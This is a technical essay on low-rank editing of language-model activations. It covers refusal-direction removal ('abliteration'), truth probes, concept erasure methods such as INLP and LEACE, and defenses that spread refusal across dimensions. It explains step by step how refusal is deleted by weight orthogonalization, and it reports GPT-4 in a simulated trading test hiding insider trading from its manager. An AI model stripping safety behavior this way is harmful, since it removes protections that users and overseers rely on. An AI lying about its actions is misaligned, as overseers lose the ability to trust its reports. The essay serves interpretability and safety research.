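# Does encoding a behavior in several dimensions protect it from low-rank removal?

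## The argument that several dimensions protect a behavior

A large language model represents text internally as long vectors of numbers, and many properties of the text correspond to directions in the space of those vectors. Low-rank removal suppresses one of the model's behaviors by editing one or a few of these directions. Its best-known target is refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that deleting one direction largely stops 13 open chat models from refusing.

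Models also distinguish internally between true and false statements, and that distinction seems to occupy more than one direction, so it is natural to expect it to resist the kind of edit that removes refusal. Part of that expectation follows from simple algebra. Assessing the rest requires distinguishing three numbers: how many dimensions carry a signal, how many of them the model uses, and how many an edit must change.

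### Directions, subspaces and rank

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token. Each layer then reads the stream and adds to it twice, once from an attention block, which moves information between positions, and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model decodes the vector at the final token into a prediction of the next token. Each vector has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3-8B, the main model that *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) examines.

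A direction $r$ is a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation $x$ on $r$, written $r^\top x$, is the number we get by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. In two dimensions, if $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the projection is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. This $r$ points along neither axis, which illustrates how a property can have a direction without having a coordinate of its own.

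A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, and its dimension is the number of those directions that are independent. For example, the combinations of $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ form the plane of points $(a,b,0)$, which has dimension two. Adding $(1,1,0)$ does not change the subspace, because $(1,1,0)$ is the sum of the first two directions.

Rank is the matching count for a matrix: the number of independent directions among its outputs. The smallest change anyone can make to a weight matrix, in terms of rank, has the form $uv^\top$. With $u = (1,2)$ and $v = (3,1)$,

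$$uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad uv^\top x = (3x_1 + x_2)\,(1,2).$$

A rank-one matrix reduces any input $x$ to one number and outputs a fixed vector multiplied by that number. A change of rank $k$ is a sum of $k$ such matrices.

### Deleting a direction from activations or from weights

Directional ablation sets the component of an activation along $r$ to zero:

$$x' = x - r r^\top x.$$

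In the example above, $x' = (2,1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, and its projection on $r$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. To remove refusal, Arditi and colleagues apply this operation at every layer and token position while the model runs, so the stream never has a component along $r$.

Weight orthogonalization gets the same result by changing the model in advance. Each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes

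$$W' = W - r r^\top W.$$

Since $r^\top r = 1$, we have $r^\top W' = r^\top W - r^\top W = 0$, so no output of $W'$ has a component along $r$. For example, if $r = (1,0)$ and $W$ has rows $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$, then $W'$ has rows $(0,0)$ and $(3,4)$, so it can still write to the second coordinate but not the first.

The two operations are equivalent because the stream is a sum. Suppose that at some point the stream $x$ has no component along $r$, and that the next block computes an inner vector $h$ from $x$ and adds $Wh$. Ablating the result gives

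$$(I - rr^\top)(x + Wh) = x + (I - rr^\top)Wh = x + W'h,$$

where the first step uses $r^\top x = 0$. The right-hand side is what the edited model computes without any ablation. So if the two versions agree before a block, they agree after it, and the argument repeats up the layers. It needs a starting point, the embedding, which must also have no component along $r$. It needs the edit to cover every writer too: the embedding matrix, every attention output matrix, every MLP output matrix, and any positional embeddings or output biases. Leave one out and that one can put $r$ back.

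The subtracted term $rr^\top W$ is a column, $r$, times a row, $r^\top W$, so each matrix changes by rank one. A model with 32 layers has 64 output matrices and an embedding, so the edit makes 65 rank-one changes, all with the same column but each with its own row. (If the matrices are placed side by side as one wide matrix, the whole edit is again of rank one.) "Rank one" here describes the space that the edit removes from the matrices' outputs, not how much of the network the edit changes.

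A single rank-one edit at one place is a different operation, though papers often use the same words for both. It is weaker in that the other layers can still write along $r$. But it is also more flexible, because $u$ and $v$ can be any vectors, so it can insert a signal as well as delete one.

### Refusal, truth tracking and honest reporting

Refusal occurs in a model's output, and researchers can count it by sending harmful requests and classifying the replies. Truth tracking is an internal difference between the activations a model forms on a true sentence, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and on a false sentence of the same form. Researchers measure it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. A model reports honestly when its output states what it internally represents as true.

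A model can track truth without reporting it honestly. Bürger and colleagues define lying as knowingly outputting false statements, and recount an experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulation. It traded on insider information, wrote in its scratchpad that it was best not to admit this, and told its manager that the trade was based on market analysis. The gap also occurs without a motive to deceive. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that pushing activations along the truth dimension nudges a model toward truthful completions, but that the model's predictions sometimes disagree with the encoding.

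An edit can therefore damage either the model's knowledge or its output, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which. The LessWrong post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* proposes measuring both probe accuracy and answer quality before and after the edit ("abliteration" is the informal name for removing refusal by orthogonalizing weights). A drop in probe accuracy means the edit erased knowledge, while worse answers with unchanged probe accuracy mean that only the output changed.

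### The premises

With these terms the argument takes four lines.

1. Refusal lies along one direction.
2. Truth tracking spans several dimensions.
3. An edit of rank $k$ removes at most $k$ dimensions.
4. So truth tracking survives small edits, including edits of the size that removes refusal.

No one appears to have published the argument in this form. Papers and forum posts defend its premises separately, and some argue that refusal is harder to remove if it occupies more dimensions. But the version that contrasts truth with refusal is an inference from their results.

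The evidence for a single refusal direction comes from deleting that direction and counting how many refusals remain. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about what an edit can do, but it has been contested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that different categories of refusal have distinct directions, although steering along any of them (adding a multiple of it to the activations) changes behavior in much the same way. A forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, argues that deleting one direction is not enough in larger models. Part of its case is that different methods of estimating the refusal direction, and even probes trained from different random seeds, give slightly different vectors. That is weak support on its own, because two different vectors, such as $(1,0)$ and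 $(0.8, 0.6)$, may both be imperfect estimates of one direction lying between them.

The evidence for truth tracking is mostly of a different kind. Bürger and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace in which the activations of true and false statements separate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes repeatedly training a probe and projecting out its direction before training the next, which yields several mutually orthogonal directions that each carry truth information across domains. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in small models, the advantage of a full probe over a single axis grows with the share of facts that the model cannot produce. These results show where a researcher can read truth information, but not whether the model uses the same dimensions. The first two premises therefore look parallel, but the first is about the number of dimensions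 a behavior depends on and the second is about the number that carry a signal.

Those counts can differ widely for refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured activations at the token where the prompt ends and the reply begins. It estimated their effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio, which equals $n$ when variance spreads evenly over $n$ directions. The ratio ranged from 8.6 to 14.7 across four models, which is lower than at other positions in the text but far more than one. Yet deleting a single direction in OLMo-3, the model with the ratio of 14.7, reduced refusals from 25% of requests to none.

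The limit on what an edit of rank $k$ can remove is a matter of algebra, at least for ablation. Projecting out $k$ directions sends a $k$-dimensional subspace to zero, so a signal that fills $m$ dimensions keeps at least $m - k$ of them. What the algebra does not settle is whether the remainder is any use. The model that Bürger and colleagues fit to their activations makes a good test case. Leaving aside an average for the topic, each activation is

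$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, $p$ (the polarity) is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones, and $t_G$ and $t_P$ are two fixed vectors. Take these as the two axes. True affirmative statements sit at $(1,1)$, false affirmative ones at $(-1,-1)$, true negated ones at $(1,-1)$ and false negated ones at $(-1,1)$. Now delete the first coordinate. A dimension survives, as promised, and among affirmative statements it still separates true from false perfectly. Over all four groups together it is worthless by itself, because true statements now sit at both $+1$ and $-1$, and so do false ones. Only a reader that also has the polarity can recover the truth value.

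Real activations seem to tolerate the removal of directions better than this toy model does. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that after one truth direction was removed, the truth of a statement could still be fully decoded from the remaining dimensions. This is the most direct support for the conclusion that truth tracking survives small edits, but it concerns only decoding. The paper calls its test of how ablation affects behavior "uninterpretable rather than negative". It also found that removing eight directions hid the signal less well than removing four, at both layers compared. An edit's rank limits how much it can remove, but a higher-rank edit does not necessarily get closer to that limit.

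Even if all four lines hold, they don't address honest reporting, which is what most people care about when they ask whether someone could edit the truthfulness out of a model. The bottleneck reply is that however many dimensions encode the truth, the step that turns it into an answer may depend on the activation only through one or a few numbers. An edit that changes those numbers can change what the model reports while leaving its truth tracking intact.

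### Who reasons from dimensions to robustness

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to refusal. They hypothesize that refusal is easy to delete because models refuse in short, formulaic phrases, which leave a concentrated trace in the activations. They therefore train models on longer refusals that contain a neutral overview of the topic, the refusal itself and an ethical reason. They aim to spread the safety signal "across multiple dimensions in the representation space" and so make it harder to isolate.

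The defense worked against the attack tested. Ordinary Llama-2-7B-chat refused all of the harmful test questions before the edit and 20.7% after it, while the version retrained with extended refusals went from 100% to 92.7%. After the edit, the ordinary versions of two small Qwen2.5 models refused 13.6% and 15.1% of the questions, and the retrained versions refused more than 90%. The edit also did more collateral damage to the retrained models. The share of coherent responses fell to 89.1% for the retrained Llama model but did not fall for the ordinary one.

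This does not show that extra dimensions protected refusal, because Abu Shairah and colleagues never counted dimensions. They measured the distance between the average activation on harmful prompts and the average on benign ones, and found that the edit shrank it less in the retrained models (in the smallest model, by 13.4% with retraining and 37.8% without). But the difference between two averages is a single vector, however many dimensions the signal occupies. If deleting $r$ leaves most of that vector intact, then $r$ pointed in a different direction. That may be because refusal now occupies several dimensions, or because it still occupies one and the attack estimated it badly. The second explanation is plausible because an extended refusal opens with a neutral overview, so the decision to refuse may come later in the text than the position where the attack estimates the direction. *INSEP*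 (2026), which proposes a rival defense, similarly objects that extended refusals spread refusal over token positions and that their inventors tested them only against the same method of estimating the direction.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proves that more dimensions give more protection in one setting. Its method plants decoy signals in the model so that an attacker who compares harmful with harmless activations estimates the wrong direction. For a fixed total energy, the best guarantee against an attack of rank $k$ comes from spreading the decoys evenly over $k$ directions, because that makes the weakest decoy as strong as possible. If the squared strengths must sum to 1, four equal decoys have strength ½ each, and any uneven split leaves at least one weaker than that. The result applies only to the decoys, and the refusal mechanism can stay as narrow as it was.

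Reblitz-Richardson's paper is the closest published work to the argument about truth, though it studies moral understanding instead. In OLMo-3, the activations that carry moral content have an effective dimension of 5. Deleting the refusal direction did not change that dimension, left a probe for moral content at 100% accuracy, and barely changed the model's moral judgments (0.73 against 0.75). As the argument predicts, the broad moral understanding survived and the narrower refusal behavior did not. But this is poor evidence that moral understanding would survive an edit aimed at it, because the edit targeted refusal, and only about a tenth of the refusal direction's length lies inside the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether refusal would become harder to remove if it drew on more of what the model understands.

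Encoding a behavior in several dimensions could also make it easier to remove. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions whose deletion changes a model's answer to a true statement from "Yes" to "No". They found several such directions in the same models, each effective on its own. If deleting any one of five directions flips the answer, an attacker needs to find only one of them.

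## How many dimensions must go to erase a concept, 2020 to 2023

Before anyone deleted refusal from a chat model, fairness researchers wanted to remove gender from the vectors that represent words and biographies, so that a hiring system built on those vectors could not use it. This work is called concept erasure, and researchers had to decide how many directions to delete. An influential early method deleted dozens, and sometimes hundreds. A 2023 proof showed that erasing a property with two values requires deleting at most one direction, as long as the edit only has to stop linear classifiers from detecting the property.

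A linear predictor multiplies each coordinate of a representation by a weight, adds the results and predicts from the total. Most probes work this way. Linear erasure means that no such predictor can do better on the property than a constant guess.

### Deleting one classifier after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows for a property with two values.

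1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights form a direction $w$.
2. Delete $w$ from every vector, which is the same operation as directional ablation. The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class.

The method is named for a classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors the classifier scores as zero. Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds remove $n$ dimensions.

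Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, with the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier at first told the two genders apart perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. For biographies represented by BERT, an early language model, they used 300 classifiers.

"Null It Out" explains the large number of dimensions by noting that several directions can each capture part of the same property, and it concludes that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. A comparison in the paper supports this. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%.

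The number of rounds INLP needs to erase a concept depends partly on how well it picks each direction, and it picks them badly. The dozens of rounds it takes to remove a word's gender are therefore not strong evidence that encoding a property in many dimensions protects it.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) replaced the classifier's direction with the difference in means, the average vector of one class minus the average of the other. On the two-gender version of the task, deleting this single direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. With neutral words as a third class, they deleted two directions and accuracy fell to 34.2%, about the same as INLP achieved in 12 rounds.

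They traced the gap to the kind of classifier that INLP trains. A support vector machine maximizes the margin between the two classes, so the few points near the boundary fix its direction. Most points in one class can still differ from those in the other along another direction, and that difference survives the deletion. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma found a related fault. The trained probe put some weight on other features even in a setup designed to favor learning only the concept's own features.

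INLP's later rounds seem to have improved the word vectors simply by shrinking the space, rather than by removing more gender information. After 35 rounds, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgments of word similarity had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead deleted the mean difference once and then 34 random directions, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average, within the range of chance variation around INLP's result. INLP also did more damage than the single deletion, changing 43 of the 120 nearest neighbors of a sample of words, compared with 8.

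### Equal averages are enough

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that a property is linearly erased exactly when all its classes have the same average vector, which explains why the difference in means works.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear reader's average output on a class equals its output on the class's average vector. Probes are trained to minimize a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The usual losses are convex, which means the loss at an average output is never more than the average of the losses. Replacing every vector with its class average therefore never increases a linear reader's loss. If the class averages are all equal, this replacement makes every vector the same, and a reader can only make a constant guess. So no linear reader can beat the best constant guess on the original vectors.

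For the other half, start from the best constant guess and ask whether a small weight on the coordinates would help. Let a fraction $q$ of the vectors belong to class 1, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the class averages. For logistic regression, the standard linear probe, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$q(1-q)(\mu_0 - \mu_1).$$

If the averages differ, this slope isn't zero, and a small step against it gives a reader that beats the constant guess.

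Let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ be the difference between the two class means. An edit $x \mapsto Px + b$ changes this difference to $P\delta$, so it erases the property exactly when $P\delta = 0$. $P$ therefore has to remove only one direction, whether the vectors have two coordinates or 4,096. With $k$ classes, the differences between means span at most $k-1$ dimensions. Belrose and colleagues checked this on BERT with 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Their method deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a classifier could still detect part of speech afterwards.

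Many matrices $P$ satisfy $P\delta = 0$. LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that moves the vectors the least, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W (x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates and the class labels, and $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to

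$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction is a scalar score that measures $x$ along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the direction a good linear classifier uses because it discounts noise that several coordinates share. The edit then subtracts that score along $\delta$, the difference in means. Apart from a constant shift, LEACE is therefore a rank-one edit $uv^\top$ in which $u$ and $v$ usually point in different directions.

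The theorem covers probes trained on a convex loss, but it doesn't cover raw accuracy. Suppose one class takes the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other takes 1, 1 and −2. Both average zero, so a trained logistic probe gives every point the same prediction, but a threshold at zero classifies two thirds of the points correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had warned about this case, in which a few outliers pull an average away from most of its class. They proposed using a high-dimensional median instead, but it takes a lot of computation, and they recommended the plain average in practice.

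### Copies, correlated noise and context

Small examples show when an edit must use more dimensions. In each, $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the noise terms average zero and don't depend on $z$.

**Copies.** Let $x = (z + n_1,\; z + n_2)$. Either coordinate alone predicts $z$, and deleting the first leaves the second intact, so the signal looks redundant. But the difference in means is $(2,2)$. Deleting the direction $(1,1)$ gives

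$$x' = \left(\tfrac{n_1 - n_2}{2},\; \tfrac{n_2 - n_1}{2}\right),$$

and $z$ has gone from both coordinates at once. The same thing happens with a thousand copies, since the difference in means is still one vector. Copying a signal into more coordinates protects it from someone who deletes coordinates, but not from someone who deletes directions.

**Correlated noise.** Let $x = (z + n,\; n)$. The second coordinate contains no information about $z$, but it lets a reader cancel the noise, because $x_1 - x_2 = z$ exactly. A good probe will therefore find the direction $(1,-1)$. Deleting it gives

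$$x' = \left(n + \tfrac{z}{2},\; n + \tfrac{z}{2}\right).$$

The signal remains at half strength, and its noise is back. If $n$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, the sign of either coordinate matches $z$ 84% of the time. INLP would need a second round, which would delete $(1,1)$ and leave nothing.

The difference in means is $(2,0)$, and deleting the direction $(1,0)$ gives $(0, n)$, which erases $z$ in one step. LEACE does better because it removes only $z$. With $\delta = (2,0)$, its formula subtracts $x_1 - x_2$ from the first coordinate and outputs $(n, n)$.

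This example also suggests why INLP can run for so long. If the classifier's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the difference in means, deleting that direction leaves a difference $\sin\theta$ times as long as the original. That is 71% at 45 degrees, as in this example, and 98% at 80 degrees. Classifiers favor directions with little noise, even where the class averages barely differ, so the angle can easily be large in a space with hundreds of dimensions. So a series of orthogonal probes that all predict a property, such as the truth probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, doesn't by itself show that more than one direction must be removed to erase that property.

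**Context.** Now suppose that the signal moves. In affirmative sentences $x = (z, 0)$, and in negated sentences $x = (0, z)$, with both kinds equally common. This is the two-dimensional truth model of Bürger and colleagues with its axes turned: their general truth direction is now $(1,1)$ and their polarity-dependent one $(1,-1)$. Over all sentences the difference in means is $(1,1)$. Deleting that direction gives

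$$(z,0) \mapsto \left(\tfrac{z}{2},\; -\tfrac{z}{2}\right), \qquad (0,z) \mapsto \left(-\tfrac{z}{2},\; \tfrac{z}{2}\right).$$

Both classes now average zero, so a single linear probe fails, but as before, a reader given the polarity can recover $z$ by switching signs. A linear probe given the polarity as an extra input would still fail, because recovering $z$ requires multiplying the coordinate by the polarity, and a linear probe can only add weighted inputs. To stop the sign-switching reader from recovering $z$, the edit has to delete both axes.

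Erasing $z$ takes one deletion when two coordinates hold copies of it, because changing $z$ always moves the average vector in the same direction. It takes two deletions when the encoding across two coordinates depends on context, because changing $z$ then moves the average in one direction in some sentences and another in others.

### The rank needed across contexts

The context example generalizes. For each context $c$, let

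$$\delta_c = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z=+1, c] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid z=-1, c].$$

An edit $x \mapsto Px + b$ turns $\delta_c$ into $P\delta_c$. By the theorem about equal averages, applied inside one context, linear readers fail there exactly when $P\delta_c = 0$. For them to fail in every context, $P$ must send every $\delta_c$ to zero, and therefore every combination of them. What the edit takes away from $x$, up to a constant, is $(I-P)x$. On any vector $v$ that $P$ sends to zero, $(I-P)v = v$, so the rank of $I-P$ cannot be smaller than the dimension of the space those vectors fill. Projecting out exactly that space reaches the limit. Hence

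$$\text{minimum rank} = \dim \operatorname{span}\{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_C\}.$$

The number of dimensions to remove is 1 for copies and 2 for the polarity example. A hundred contexts also need only 2 if their differences all lie in one plane. The rule applies when the edit is the same in every context. Someone who could detect the context and switch edits would never need to delete more than one direction at a time.

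In real data, sampling error prevents the estimated differences from different contexts from being exactly parallel, so applying the rule literally will almost always give a count of dimensions equal to the number of contexts. It is more useful to measure how far the differences depart from a smaller subspace and compare that with what chance would produce.

Unbalanced data cause a different problem. If the context example gains a third coordinate for polarity, $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated, and 80% of true sentences but only 20% of false ones are affirmative, the overall difference in means becomes $(1,\, 1,\, 1.2)$. Its largest component is polarity, not truth. Deleting this direction damages the model's record of polarity and still leaves truth readable within each kind of sentence.

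In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the two-context version of the rule and studied this kind of imbalance in image models. They showed that for a two-valued property and two contexts, an edit must delete the span of the two within-context differences, which has at most two dimensions. They also proved that when context and property are associated, no edit can erase the property both overall and within each context without also destroying the linear signal for the context.

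He and colleagues ran their main test on 19,237 chest X-rays. The context was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the property to hide was whether the image showed a chest tube, which is part of the treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without one. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 means no information. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theorem requires. But the score of a linear probe for the collapsed lung, which the edit was not meant to hide, dropped from 0.907 to 0.731 on new images. Their own edit, which deletes the within-context differences instead, kept that score at 0.865.

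To check that the leftover signal was not sampling error, they also fitted both edits directly on the images under attack. After LEACE, a linear classifier given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 at detecting the tube within the two groups of patients. After the within-context edit, it scored 0.502 and 0.483. The rule predicts this difference, but the leak is small and the analysis was added after the planned experiments. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that gender could be hidden across a whole set of biographies and still be readable among those of nurses, and they adapted INLP to train each classifier within a single profession.

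### What nonlinear readers can still recover

Classes with equal means can still differ in spread. Suppose $x$ is a single number centered on zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 when $z = +1$ and 3 when $z = -1$. The means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and a classifier that squares $x$ can still predict $z$ fairly well.

Here deleting the one coordinate would remove the signal, so a nonlinear signal can occupy a single dimension, but it can also occupy many. Suppose one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and the other on a sphere of radius 2, with the same mean in every direction. If $d$ is large and an edit deletes $k$ directions, the vector of the remaining $d-k$ coordinates still tends to be twice as long in the second class, so measuring its length separates the classes until very few coordinates are left. Linear erasure therefore doesn't need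 to delete any directions, but removing the signal completely requires deleting all $d$.

Real vectors can retain nonlinear information about a concept after erasure. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 81.6% after the single deletion along the difference in means. Deleting more directions had not reduced what the network could recover. He and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they tried LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image models. On new faces, linear readers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903 without being told the context. So most of the information LEACE left there was nonlinear, and the within-context effect accounts for much less of it.

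*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) has the best figures for language models. They erased gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and safety from the middle layers of 13 models, then trained a new neural network to predict each concept from what remained. After LEACE, the network still beat guessing the majority class by about 18 to 19 percentage points on average. Linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy, though, and gender was the hardest to remove. Adding a rank-two edit targeting the directions in which the classes differ most in spread cut the average margin to about 9 points.

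The full method removes most of the rest by adapting the edit to each activation instead of deleting a fixed set of directions. It trains a neural network to predict the concept and finds, for each activation, the direction in which that prediction changes fastest. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary, takes a limited step, and repeats, retraining the network from time to time. The excess fell to 1.6 points when the edit could lower accuracy on a related concept (such as profession when erasing gender) by at most one point, and to about zero when the limit was three points. These averages exclude cases where the edit exceeded its limit, which were 6 of 39 under the one-point limit. An otherwise similar method that could step in any direction left an excess of 6 to 10 points.

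Rank isn't a useful measure of edits like this, because each activation moves in its own direction. An earlier method, from *Shielded Representations* (2023), also followed a neural network's gradients, and its designers saw an advantage in not reducing the rank of the vectors. A property can therefore become much harder to read even if the vectors lose no dimensions. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score in these tests doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. They tested with one kind of small network, and another way of reading the property might do better.

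Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can efficiently stop every reader from recovering a concept without damaging the vectors, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data came about. This is because the information could in principle be encrypted, and an eraser would then have to break the encryption. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the minimum amount of information such an edit must lose. Under its assumptions, which include a finite set of vectors and no vector shared between classes, perfectly erasing an evenly split two-valued property loses at least one bit per vector. That is very little, but the loss can't always be kept to this minimum.

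Even after perfect erasure, which makes the vector statistically independent of the property $z$, a reader with outside knowledge can still recover $z$. He and colleagues give an example in which the context and the property are independent fair coin flips, and the edited vector records only whether they match. The vector alone gives no information about the property, but anyone who also knows the context can work it out with certainty. In a transformer, this outside knowledge could easily be available, because later layers combine information from several token positions, and a negation may still be readable at one position after someone has edited another.

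### Erasure inside a working model

Linear erasure can greatly worsen a language model's predictions, even though LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear readers such as the rest of the network. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer. In LLaMA-7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. The models therefore depended on a signal that a low-rank edit could remove.

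The size of the effect also depended on the method of editing. Another method, SAL, deletes the same linear information but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, and it raised the loss in LLaMA-7B to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to collateral damage, and note that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech. Similarly, when ablating a truth direction makes a model's answers worse, collateral damage may be part of the cause.

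They also erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. The model's predictions worsened most at layer 11, near the end of the network, whereas earlier work had found that probes predicted part of speech most accurately from earlier layers.

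## Truth found in two dimensions, refusal in one, 2023 to 2024

The contrast between truth and refusal rests mainly on two papers from 2024, one by Bürger and colleagues on truth and one by Arditi and colleagues on refusal. Bürger's group counted dimensions by reading activations, while Arditi's group counted them by editing activations. In 2023, two other researchers had tried to change whether a model classified a statement as true, and using a single direction often came close to reversing the classification.

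### Changing a verdict with one direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Meta's open LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They assembled thousands of short statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. The models had very likely learned whether each statement was true.

They also negated some of the statements with "not", which helps separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, even though that makes the statement false. For the Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.95 for affirmative statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

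To find where a model represents a statement's truth, the researchers gave it two labeled examples and then the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. In the 13B model, three groups of replacements pushed the answer toward "TRUE": at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last position before the answer. The researchers looked for truth in the activations at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole statement but not yet begun to answer.

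There they computed the difference in means between true and false statements, which they call the mass-mean direction, and compared it with the direction of a logistic-regression probe. The test was to make the model mislabel statements about Spanish words. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. Let $D$ be the average of the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

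$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}},$$

and the effect on true statements has the same form with the roles swapped. Suppose $D$ is −0.6 on false statements and 0.8 on true ones, and the shift raises the first number to 0.52. The effect is then $1.12/1.4 = 0.8$. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

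| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
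| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

So a direction computed from sentences about cities can nearly reverse a model's verdicts about Spanish vocabulary.

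In the 13B model, shifting along the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect than shifting along the logistic regression direction, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Geometry may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. If the probe's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the difference in means $\delta$, the shift has length $|\delta|\cos\theta$, and its component along $\delta$ is $|\delta|\cos^2\theta$. That component covers 25% of the distance between the two averages at 60 degrees and 3% at 80 degrees.

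The last two rows are harder to explain. Their direction came from nonfactual text ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one, and probes trained on that text did worse than chance at detecting truth in some datasets. Yet the mass-mean version of the direction moved the 13B model's verdict on false statements by 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true Spanish translations are also probable ones, but they list the result among their open questions. The experiment shows that one direction can change a verdict, but not that the direction represents truth rather than something that usually accompanies it.

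### Negation adds a second direction

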